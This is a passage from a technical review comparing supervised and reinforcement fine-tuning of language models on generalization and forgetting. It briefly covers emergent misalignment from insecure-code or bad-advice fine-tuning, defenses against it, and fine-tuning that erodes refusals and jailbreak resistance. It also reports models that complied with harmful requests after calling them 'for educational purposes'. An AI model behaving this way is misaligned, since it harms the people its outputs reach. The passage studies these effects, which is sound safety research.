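The penalty is zero while d stays between the limits, so the student can learn the number task freely. Outside the limits, it opposes only movement along this one measure. Misaligned answers fell to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. This is good evidence of a change in what the student learned, because it still learned the task from the same data but acquired much less of the trait. Liu and colleagues also measured misalignment from the student's free-form answers, so the improvement was not limited to the quantity they penalized.

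All these targeted methods depend on knowing the unwanted trait in advance, and a direction that works for one model may fail for another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a test with two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical version's own misalignment direction from its activations made that version less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code version's direction made it significantly more misaligned. Although the test removed directions after training, not during it, the result is a reason not to reuse one direction for every dataset.

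A constraint may also stop working when training continues for longer. Liu and colleagues cite BLOCK-EM, a defense that restricts selected internal features linked to misalignment. It suppressed misalignment in short runs, but the misalignment returned with longer training, possibly because the model had learned to produce it through other features.

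## Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning compared on new tasks

In most of the experiments described so far, the model learned by imitating examples. Replacing imitation with reward is a larger change of procedure. "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", a 2025 paper whose title many researchers now repeat, claims that a model trained with RL performs better than one trained with SFT when the rules of a task change or when the model moves to another subject. The evidence is about skill, such as how often a model solves a puzzle, not honesty or willingness to cause harm.

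### Changing the rules of a game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In the first, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards, using each card once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. The prompt stated the rule in both cases. For example, a king, a two and two aces make 24 as (10 + 2) × (1 + 1) under the training rule and as 13 × 2 − 1 − 1 under the test rule, so a model that still counts the king as 10 gives a wrong answer in the test.

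The second task is to follow directions through city streets. The model gave compass commands such as "north" during training and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test.

When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the card game, it failed because the model gave rambling answers that the reward function could not score. They therefore first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The table gives the percentage of hands solved or of single navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rules.

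| Task | Shared checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Chu and colleagues plot the results under the training rules but don't give exact figures. They single out the card game with images as a case where SFT failed to match RL even on the training rule, and no SFT setting they tried there exceeded about 30%. In that version, SFT's weak test results could partly reflect poor learning of the training task.

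They also changed the model's visual input while keeping the rules the same. After training on black cards, RL raised accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised the share of routes completed in a nine-city test from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so RL's gain is 11 routes and SFT's loss is one.

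The model received different information in SFT and RL. In SFT, each prompt came with one expert answer, while in RL the model could try a hand up to five times and got feedback from a checking program on what was wrong after each failure. The test also allowed repeated attempts and counted a hand as solved if any attempt succeeded, which matched the format of RL training. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt in RL, its gain under the changed card rule was 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 when they allowed ten.

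Feedback therefore explains much of RL's gain in the card game, but not SFT's decline. Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on examples that contained mistakes and the checker's messages, and performance under the changed rule still fell.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied a more realistic kind of transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems and testing it on other subjects. For SFT, they used step-by-step solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct answers. For RL, the 14B model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for correct answers.

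Both methods raised the average mathematics score, from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and 53.8% with RL. On four tests of other reasoning, including science and programming, the average rose from 30.2% to 45.3% with SFT and 51.0% with RL. The methods differed most on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage, where the average fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with SFT but rose to 53.2% with RL.

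Some of these scores are too low to be measures of knowledge. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual statements from invented ones, the SFT model scored 2.3%, far below what guessing would achieve. The model was probably failing to give its answers in the format the scoring program required. That failure would matter in a product, but it wouldn't show that the model had lost the ability to recognize false statements.

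Huan and colleagues also compared a wider set of models, most of them trained by other developers. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models did worse than their base models, while four of the five RL models did better. This is weak evidence at best, because the models differ in base model, data and size. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence, although it matched only the problems and the number of passes over them. The SFT model was trained on one solution per problem, written by another model, while the RL model was trained on many attempts of its own.

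### Changing the demonstrations

If SFT fails because of the examples typically used, better examples should fix the problem. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

After ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 98% of Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands (up, down, left and right) and on none when the prompt renamed the commands. When the researchers kept the renamed commands in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, success rose to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training. The near-total failure in Chu and colleagues' navigation test could have the same cause, since a model that keeps answering "north" fails wherever the only valid answers are "left"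 and "right".

Lin and colleagues changed the SFT data in two ways. First, they varied the prompts. In Sokoban, each example gave the four moves new random names, and in the card game, the face cards took several values. Second, they replaced bare answers with written reasoning that led to the answer. The table shows the percentage of card hands that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved.

| Training | Face cards count 10 (training rule) | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
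|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, answers with varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, reasoning with one prompt | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, reasoning with varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues attribute much of SFT's apparent memorization to training on prompts that never vary. This explanation fits Sokoban, where varied prompts alone raised success with renamed commands from zero to between 84% and 92%. It also fits the card game when face cards count as 5. But on the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, varied prompts raised accuracy only to 6%, and nearly all of the improvement came from written reasoning. That rule requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training, so following the instruction is not enough.

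Changing only the training procedure, not the data, also closed part of the gap. When Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving Llama's weights away from their original values, its success rate in Sokoban with renamed commands rose from zero to between 48% and 67%. Its success rate with the usual commands fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, the penalty hardly helped under the 11, 12, 13 rule.

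The comparison with RL favors SFT in several ways. The written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after it had been trained with RL on the same tasks. The RL runs began with ten steps of SFT on this reasoning, but the researchers report no RL run with varied prompts. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. In Sokoban, RL brought Llama to only 43% under the training conditions, so that run is weak evidence of how well RL transfers once it has worked. The experiment shows that SFT can train a model to handle changed rules, but not that it can do so without RL somewhere in the process.

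### Training for longer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the length of training can reverse the conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, the same model Huan and colleagues used, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning generated by Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but only a little at programming and science, and it had become worse at following instructions, which matched the earlier finding.

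Ren and colleagues then trained for eight passes. Scores in several other subjects fell at first, recovered, and ended higher than they started. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction-following from 64.2% to 68.9%. The model's answers became very long during the dip and shortened as scores recovered.

Both the amount of training and the repetition of examples affected scores. With the number of updates fixed at 640, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. But too much training, with 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, lowered scores broadly, even in mathematics.

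Huan and colleagues stopped SFT after 1.5 passes to match their RL run, possibly when SFT performance was near its low point. Ren and colleagues' longer SFT run gained 17.6 points in programming and 19.2 in science, while Huan and colleagues' RL run gained 10.9 and 15.1. These gains are only roughly comparable because the two groups recorded different scores for the same model before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues ran no RL in these experiments, and a longer RL run might also have gained more.

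Data quality had a large effect. When Ren and colleagues used lower-quality solutions from NuminaMath, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and the instruction-following score from 64.2% to 52.8%. Training on long reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the science score to 53.0%, compared with 48.3% for training on only the final explanations from the good mathematics data. A model can apparently learn habits such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail from a simple game and use them on other tasks.

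The results also depended on the starting model. When trained on the same long reasoning, stronger models improved across many subjects, while weaker ones gained little or got worse and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits. An experiment on one small model could therefore make SFT look worse than it would on a larger one.

### Restoring what SFT lost

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, suggest that RL's advantage comes partly from repairing damage from SFT. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the card game, first with SFT and then with RL, and tracked accuracy under the changed rule throughout.

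Llama's accuracy peaked at 17.52% early in SFT, fell to 8.97% by the end, and rose to 15.38% after RL. Qwen's fell from 19.67% to 17.09%, then rose to 19.66%. RL recovered about 75% of Llama's loss (Jin and colleagues say 85%, which doesn't match their figures) and nearly all of Qwen's, but neither model passed its earlier peak. The Qwen result is weak evidence because the percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands, which would make the whole decline six hands.

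The early peak seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' early dip, but the difference probably comes from the data. Stopping early helps with the card game because it has one fixed rule, which a model can soon learn to assume always holds. It hurts with long reasoning on varied problems, which takes many passes to learn.

To find out what SFT had changed and RL had restored, Jin and colleagues split the models' weight matrices into directions and strengths using a singular value decomposition, as in the description of Muon. Changing a matrix's directions can change what it does even if its strengths stay the same. For example, a matrix that triples the first of two inputs and leaves the second unchanged has strengths of 3 and 1. Turning its directions by 90 degrees gives a matrix with the same strengths that triples the second input and leaves the first unchanged.

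Both SFT and RL barely changed the strengths but turned the directions considerably. In one matrix, the angles ranged from about 25 to 30 degrees for the strongest directions to nearly 90 degrees for the weakest. The researchers then restored the original model's directions in parts of the SFT model while keeping the new strengths. Doing this for the strongest 20% of directions, or for those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of performance under the changed rule. In a reverse test, giving the RL model the SFT model's directions lowered Llama's accuracy from 16.2% to 10.6% and Qwen's from 19.8% to 19.0%.

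These swaps reveal less than they seem to, because the strengths had hardly changed. Restoring a matrix's original directions therefore almost restores the original matrix, and giving the RL model the SFT directions almost recreates the SFT model. The swaps help locate the damage, but they mostly confirm that undoing SFT undoes its effects. Large angles can also be misleading, because a tiny change to a matrix can turn its directions a long way when two strengths are nearly equal. SFT and RL turned the directions by almost the same amounts, so the size of the rotation can't explain why SFT did harm and RL repaired it.

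The recovery itself has more support. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), a follow-up with the same first author, reports that RL restores ability lost late in SFT but rarely beats the best SFT checkpoint. The result was checked across tasks, seeds and RL algorithms. Both lines of work also show a limit to RL. Chu and colleagues could not use it to restore the accuracy of a navigation model that SFT had pushed below 1% under the changed rule. But RL may do more than restore lost ability, since their RL runs improved on the shared checkpoint in every test. It is unclear whether an earlier SFT checkpoint would have done equally well.

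### Closer matches between the two methods

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement fine-tuning in others. They compared checkpoints that solved the same share of those problems, rather than checkpoints that had received the same amount of training. They then tested the checkpoints on the same problems in another programming language, the same problems with a new story, different problems of the same type, and unrelated problems.

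When each model solved about 70% of the training problems, the RL model solved 63% of them in the new language and the SFT model 44%. The RL model also scored higher with a new story (43% to 29%), on different problems of the same type (32% to 18%), and on unrelated problems (34% to 20%). The untrained model had scored 29% with the new story and 24% on different problems of the same type, so SFT had not improved the new-story score and had lowered the other. When the researchers compared checkpoints at about 40% success on the training problems, SFT did better in the new language, but RL still did better on the other three tests.

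This is the best evidence for the original claim, because differences in how much the models had learned can't explain it. But the SFT model was trained on reference solutions, while the RL model was trained on its own. When Zhang and colleagues ran SFT on correct solutions the model had written itself, the model kept more of its ability on distant problems. Part of the gap therefore depends on whether the training samples come from the model itself, which also affects how much it forgets.

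Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the quantity of data. RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. During that run the model made eight attempts at each problem, whereas SFT normally gets one correct solution. The researchers gave SFT progressively more:

1. With one correct solution per problem, SFT trailed RL. Solutions by the finished RL model worked better than those by the larger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of 70% and 30% worked best.
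2. With as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL.
3. With about 98,000 wrong attempts added, to match everything RL had generated, SFT did about as well as RL.
4. With that quantity and a mixture of 90% from the RL model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

Imitating attempts with wrong final answers helps because they can still contain many correct steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rare problem-solving methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often in other subjects.

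Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem about a very small attention model, in which RL learns all the correct answers to a question equally, while SFT generalizes only to methods that are common enough in its data. However, their model starts with all the correct answers equally likely, so RL does not come to favor one. In the earlier three-answer example, one correct answer started out four times as likely as the other, and policy gradient widened the gap. A pretrained model usually starts with such differences, so the theorem probably makes RL look better than it is.

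As in Huan and colleagues' results, some of the apparent improvement in general reasoning is probably better formatting. Two of the twelve tests account for more than half of RL's average gain, and the untrained model scored about 10% on each. On one of them, the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions lowered the score from 9.2% to 1.1%, well below random guessing.

None of the five direct comparisons holds everything constant.

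| Study | What SFT and RL shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, training rule, computing power | SFT had single expert answers; RL had feedback and several attempts |
| Huan and colleagues | Base model, problems, passes over them | SFT had one solution per problem from a larger model; RL had 16 attempts of its own |
| Lin and colleagues | Base models, tasks | The best SFT runs had varied prompts and far more reasoning examples; RL had one prompt |
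| Zhang and colleagues | Base model, problems, success on them | SFT had reference solutions; RL had its own |
| Hou and colleagues | Base model, problems, number of attempts | SFT copied a finished RL model and a larger model; RL started from scratch |

### What survives of the claim

Models trained only with SFT have followed new rules and improved in subjects they did not train on when their training included varied prompts, written reasoning or enough passes over good data, so "SFT memorizes" is false as a general rule. But when SFT uses one fixed prompt and a single short or reference answer per problem, RL on the same problems usually generalizes better to new tasks, even when both methods do equally well on the training problems.

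The SFT results that compare best with RL used data generated by models that had already been trained with RL. This suggests that much of RL's benefit lies in the samples it generates, which another model can learn to imitate. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between SFT and RL comes from the reward and how much from the data. A developer who already has such samples may not need RL, but one who has only problems and a way to check answers still needs some way to generate the samples.

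These results apply to dispositions only by extension. Just as the Sokoban model ignored renamed commands, a model trained on refusals that all come with the same system prompt might learn to refuse only when it sees that prompt. Varying the prompts would be a sensible precaution under either method. But solving a card game under a new rule doesn't make a model more honest, and better reasoning can come with worse behavior. Ren and colleagues found that long-reasoning SFT improved programming and science but also made models more likely to fulfill harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes".

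## On-policy and off-policy training compared on what a model forgets

Several research groups have tested whether on-policy training, which uses the model's own current answers, causes less forgetting than SFT on answers from elsewhere.

Most of them use GRPO as the on-policy method, a form of RL that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. Many versions also rescale these weights.

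### Forgetting at equal success on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing which software calls will fulfil a request). They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. SFT and RL used the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and the researchers kept one correct answer per prompt. RL gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, truthfulness and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

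The researchers trained dozens of models per method with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting each method reached. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the old tasks hardly changed. The SFT models reached similar success on the new task only by losing earlier abilities. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp loss, while in chemistry and tool use most of the loss came as accuracy on the new task got high.

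Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction-following, general knowledge or the arithmetic game Countdown, then tested it on the other two and on competition mathematics. They also tested whether the models refused harmful requests (WildGuardTest) and resisted prompts written to get around their refusals (WildJailbreak). The answers used for SFT came from Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models, and a negative loss is an improvement.

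| Model and new task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
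| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT learned more than GRPO only on instruction-following and, by a small margin with Qwen, on knowledge, so extra learning can't explain most of its drops on other tasks. Some of the drops look too large to be lost knowledge. Before training, Llama 8B's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. After training on Countdown, the rate was 42.0% with RL and 0.0% with SFT, probably because the SFT model had stopped giving usable chat answers.

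### How much of the gap is tuning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that much of this forgetting comes from the SFT settings. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with three seeds each, then repeated the SFT runs on the same examples with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch. Each cell in the table below gives the gain on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks.

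| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +9.34, −33.00 | +12.13, +0.55 | +11.95, −1.22 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.56, −25.92 | +18.16, −1.60 | +21.39, −1.97 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | +4.32, −24.00 | +6.23, −2.72 | +8.65, −0.09 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.25, −20.77 | +24.61, −3.88 | +21.60, −0.26 |

With gentler SFT, the 8B model retained its earlier abilities about as well as it did with GRPO, but improved somewhat less at following instructions. The 1B model still retained slightly more with GRPO.

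Chen and colleagues had already tried a lower learning rate, using correct answers written by the starting model, but the model then learned the task less well, even with ten passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues also cut the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32, which gives four to eight times as many updates per pass. That may be why their models still learned. The original settings are also unclear. Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.000005 for the 8B model, but Joshi and colleagues followed the released training script and used ten times that for SFT.

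The objection is weaker against Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried many settings. Even so, the two groups got different results on the same chemistry task. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters reached high accuracy only by forgetting a lot. Joshi and colleagues trained a 7B model that gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost an average of 1.4 points across nine older abilities. Their learning rate and batch size were within the range that Shenfeld and colleagues had tried, so tuning alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues took their data from a later study by Shenfeld's group, so different example answers may be part of the reason.

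They also tested an on-policy method called self-distillation. The model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, which has been shown a correct demonstration, supplies the target probabilities for each token. This method preserved old abilities over a wider range of learning rates than SFT did. With tuned settings, it also did better on bar-exam questions, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4 on old abilities, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. But when the researchers chose settings only for success on the new task, self-distillation, like SFT, forgot more than necessary. On-policy training therefore makes forgetting easier to avoid, but a carefully tuned off-policy run can sometimes do as well.

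### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete training runs to find out what determines forgetting. This would have taken too much compute with language models, so they built a small task instead. A network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the correct outputs are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They first trained the network on 500 of these images, each labeled with a random correct digit, and on 500 pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it got at recognizing clothing.

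One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity. The starting network had learned to spread its answers over all the digits with the right parity, so training it to output 0 for every even digit forces a large change that the task doesn't require.

Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task's images, where π₀ is the starting network and π is the fine-tuned one. The two SFT datasets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting but fell on the same curve. The fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The fit for the language models explained 71%, and the researchers attribute the rest to measurement noise.

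Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the digit task:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in the network's activations, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

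The policy-gradient theorem concerns KL(π‖π₀), the opposite direction from the best predictor, but the two fit almost equally well here.

The researchers also ruled out sparse updates as the reason RL causes less forgetting than SFT. Other researchers had reported that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights, while SFT changes most of them. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. In this format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so an update of 0.00001 is lost to rounding. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse and the models performed the same.

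KL divergence has predicted forgetting less reliably elsewhere. In two of Chen and colleagues' smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27), partly because KL values differ greatly between tasks. Qwen 1.5B had a KL of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown and lost only 0.9 points on other tasks. After SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions, it had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points per comparison.

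A deeper difficulty is that KL on the new task measures change in the wrong place. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses the old task's prompts instead:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B·√(H·K/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and K is the average KL(π_old‖π) per token on the old prompts. If rewards run from 0 to 1, answers have up to 100 tokens and K is 0.0002, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. KL on the new prompts doesn't appear in the bound, and Luo and colleagues argue that it is a fair substitute only when the new and old tasks are similar. They found that standard RL did suffer serious forgetting on a sequence of five recent image-based tasks, including navigation and financial charts, which they chose to be unfamiliar to the model.

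In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen models on mathematics and measured how far the models' predictions moved on mathematics and on seven other benchmarks, using a symmetric relative of KL. Change on the other benchmarks tracked forgetting more consistently than change on mathematics did. For example, when a 7B model was trained to imitate a different, slightly larger Qwen model, its predictions on mathematics moved less than a sixth as far as they did under RL. Yet it lost 2.7 points on the other benchmarks, while the RL model gained 0.2. KL on the new task may therefore be a good guide to forgetting when comparing runs on the same task from the same starting model, but not in every case.

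### On-policy samples or negative examples

RL differs from SFT in using the model's own answers, but also in pushing down the wrong ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry task with four objectives:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

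1–0 Reinforce gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written. For SimPO, the researchers paired the SFT answers with wrong answers from another model. Models trained with 1–0 Reinforce forgot roughly as little as those trained with GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Both on-policy methods also reached the same success with a smaller KL divergence than the off-policy methods.

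This is strong evidence that negative examples aren't the cause, although it comes from one task. The most informative comparison is between 1–0 Reinforce and SFT, since both only raise the probability of correct answers. Comparing SimPO with GRPO is less informative because their losses also differ in form.

Chen and colleagues tested two other features of GRPO. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older method that uses the raw reward without comparing it with the group's average. Models trained with REINFORCE generally learned less but also forgot little. The low forgetting on Countdown is weak evidence, because Llama 8B gained only 7.5 points on that task. On knowledge questions, the same model gained 8.6 points with no loss elsewhere, while with SFT it gained 11.1 points and lost 38.5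 elsewhere.

Both groups present these results as evidence against *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Lai and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. With SFT, final accuracy averaged 10.4 points below each task's best, compared with 2.3 points below with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty made training unstable but barely changed final accuracy on the tasks, and removing written reasoning had little effect on average.

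Their explanation is that GRPO updates selectively. If all the sampled answers to a question earn the same reward, none is better or worse than average, so the reward produces no update. GRPO therefore skips questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, while SFT pushes the model toward the reference answer on every question.

The experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues don't fully rule this out. They show that neither negative examples nor the comparison with the group's average is necessary. But 1–0 Reinforce and REINFORCE share half of GRPO's selectivity, because they also get no signal from a question when every sampled answer is wrong. That half results from on-policy sampling, since a model can be rewarded only for answers it already sometimes gives.

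Chen and colleagues provide better evidence against Lai and colleagues in a different experiment, where they ran SFT on correct answers from the starting model. This limits training to questions the model could already answer, yet Llama 1B still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on knowledge questions. Skipping questions that are too hard is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, at least at the learning rate they used.

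Lai and colleagues' evidence is also limited. They ran each method once and used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL. SFT also learned much more about pathology images, scoring 62.2% on questions about them against GRPO's 41.3%. When they ran GRPO without the questions the model couldn't answer, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that such questions add harmful noise.

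### When SFT gets the right samples

GRPO generates new answers at every step, which is slow. To test how often the answers need to be regenerated, Chen and colleagues ran SFT with the current model writing new answers at the start of each pass over the data. On two Qwen models, this matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Models forgot far more when trained on a single set of answers written by the starting model.

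In theory, the two methods are nearly the same during the first pass, when the current model is still the starting model. Unless the runs differed in some other setting, most of the extra forgetting must therefore come from training on old answers again.

A more decisive test is to use a different training method on the same answers. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one network with RL, then used SFT to train another on its outputs. The second network learned and forgot as much as the first, so the reward had no further benefit once the samples existed.

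They then calculated the ideal labels by keeping the starting network's probabilities for the correct digits and rescaling them to add up to 1. For example, if the network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and all the odd digits together 0.20, the ideal labels for an even image are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each used 20% of the time. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, even though SFT is off-policy and the labels stayed fixed throughout training.

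The ideal-label test has no direct equivalent in language models, because nobody can list every acceptable answer to a chemistry question with its probability. But SFT can reuse RL's samples. Chen and colleagues trained language models with SFT on the answers generated during GRPO training. These models learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than the GRPO models.

Xu and colleagues kept the sampling on-policy and changed what the model learned from its samples. A student model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a fixed teacher, the same base model after either SFT or RL, supplied target probabilities for each token. With an RL-trained teacher, Qwen3-8B gained 14.2 points in mathematics and 0.8 on other benchmarks. With an SFT-trained teacher, it gained 13.0 in mathematics but lost 4.1 on the other benchmarks, more than the 2.8 it lost under direct SFT. Training on its own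 samples therefore did not prevent the student from forgetting when the teacher had already forgotten.

On-policy sampling may still help somewhat. In the three other models for which Xu and colleagues give full figures, students of SFT-trained teachers lost less than models trained directly with SFT. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model trained with harsh SFT retained 83% of its earlier performance, while a student that learned from that model using the student's own samples retained 95%. The outputs of both had drifted equally far from the original model's.

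Together, these controls suggest that forgetting depends largely on which answers training makes more likely. RL tends to reinforce answers close to those the model already gives, and SFT on similar answers can have the same advantage. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) also attributes RL's advantage to the distribution of its samples.

Correct answers from another source can harm a model because they also carry that source's style. A chemistry answer from GPT-4o, for example, contains GPT-4o's phrasing and layout as well as the right choice. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a simple classifier and shows that training on correct labels can disrupt its earlier predictions when the training also fits the style of those labels.

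Much of the difference in forgetting between RL and SFT therefore arises because the training procedure changes the data the model learns from. The same seems true of generalization to new tasks.

The same reasoning suggests a remedy that takes little extra compute. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the model answer a few old prompts, keeps the answers that score well, and mixes them into ordinary SFT data. The paper attributes the benefit to the answers coming from the model's own distribution. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the original data, so answer quality must matter too.

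Learning rate and batch size, by contrast, can change how much a model forgets without changing the samples it trains on. In Joshi and colleagues' reruns, one SFT model lost 33 points and another lost none, though both trained on the same examples.

### Refusals and truthfulness

Average scores can hide changes in the behaviors that matter most for safety. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Joshi and colleagues report these behaviors separately, using the settings that gave each method its best combined score for learning and retention. Higher is better in every column.

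| New task and method | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.2 | 21.5 | 47.9 |
| Chemistry, SFT | 75.1 | 18.0 | 45.4 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 73.0 | 13.4 | 46.7 |
| Tool use, SFT | 73.8 | 17.6 | 42.1 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 74.3 | 15.8 | 47.0 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 65.2 | 10.7 | 39.3 |
| Bar exam, self-distillation | 70.9 | 11.8 | 45.4 |

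Every score fell, although none of the new tasks were related to safety. Self-distillation, which is on-policy, preserved truthfulness better than SFT in all three cases, but it left the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks than SFT did after training on chemistry and tool use.

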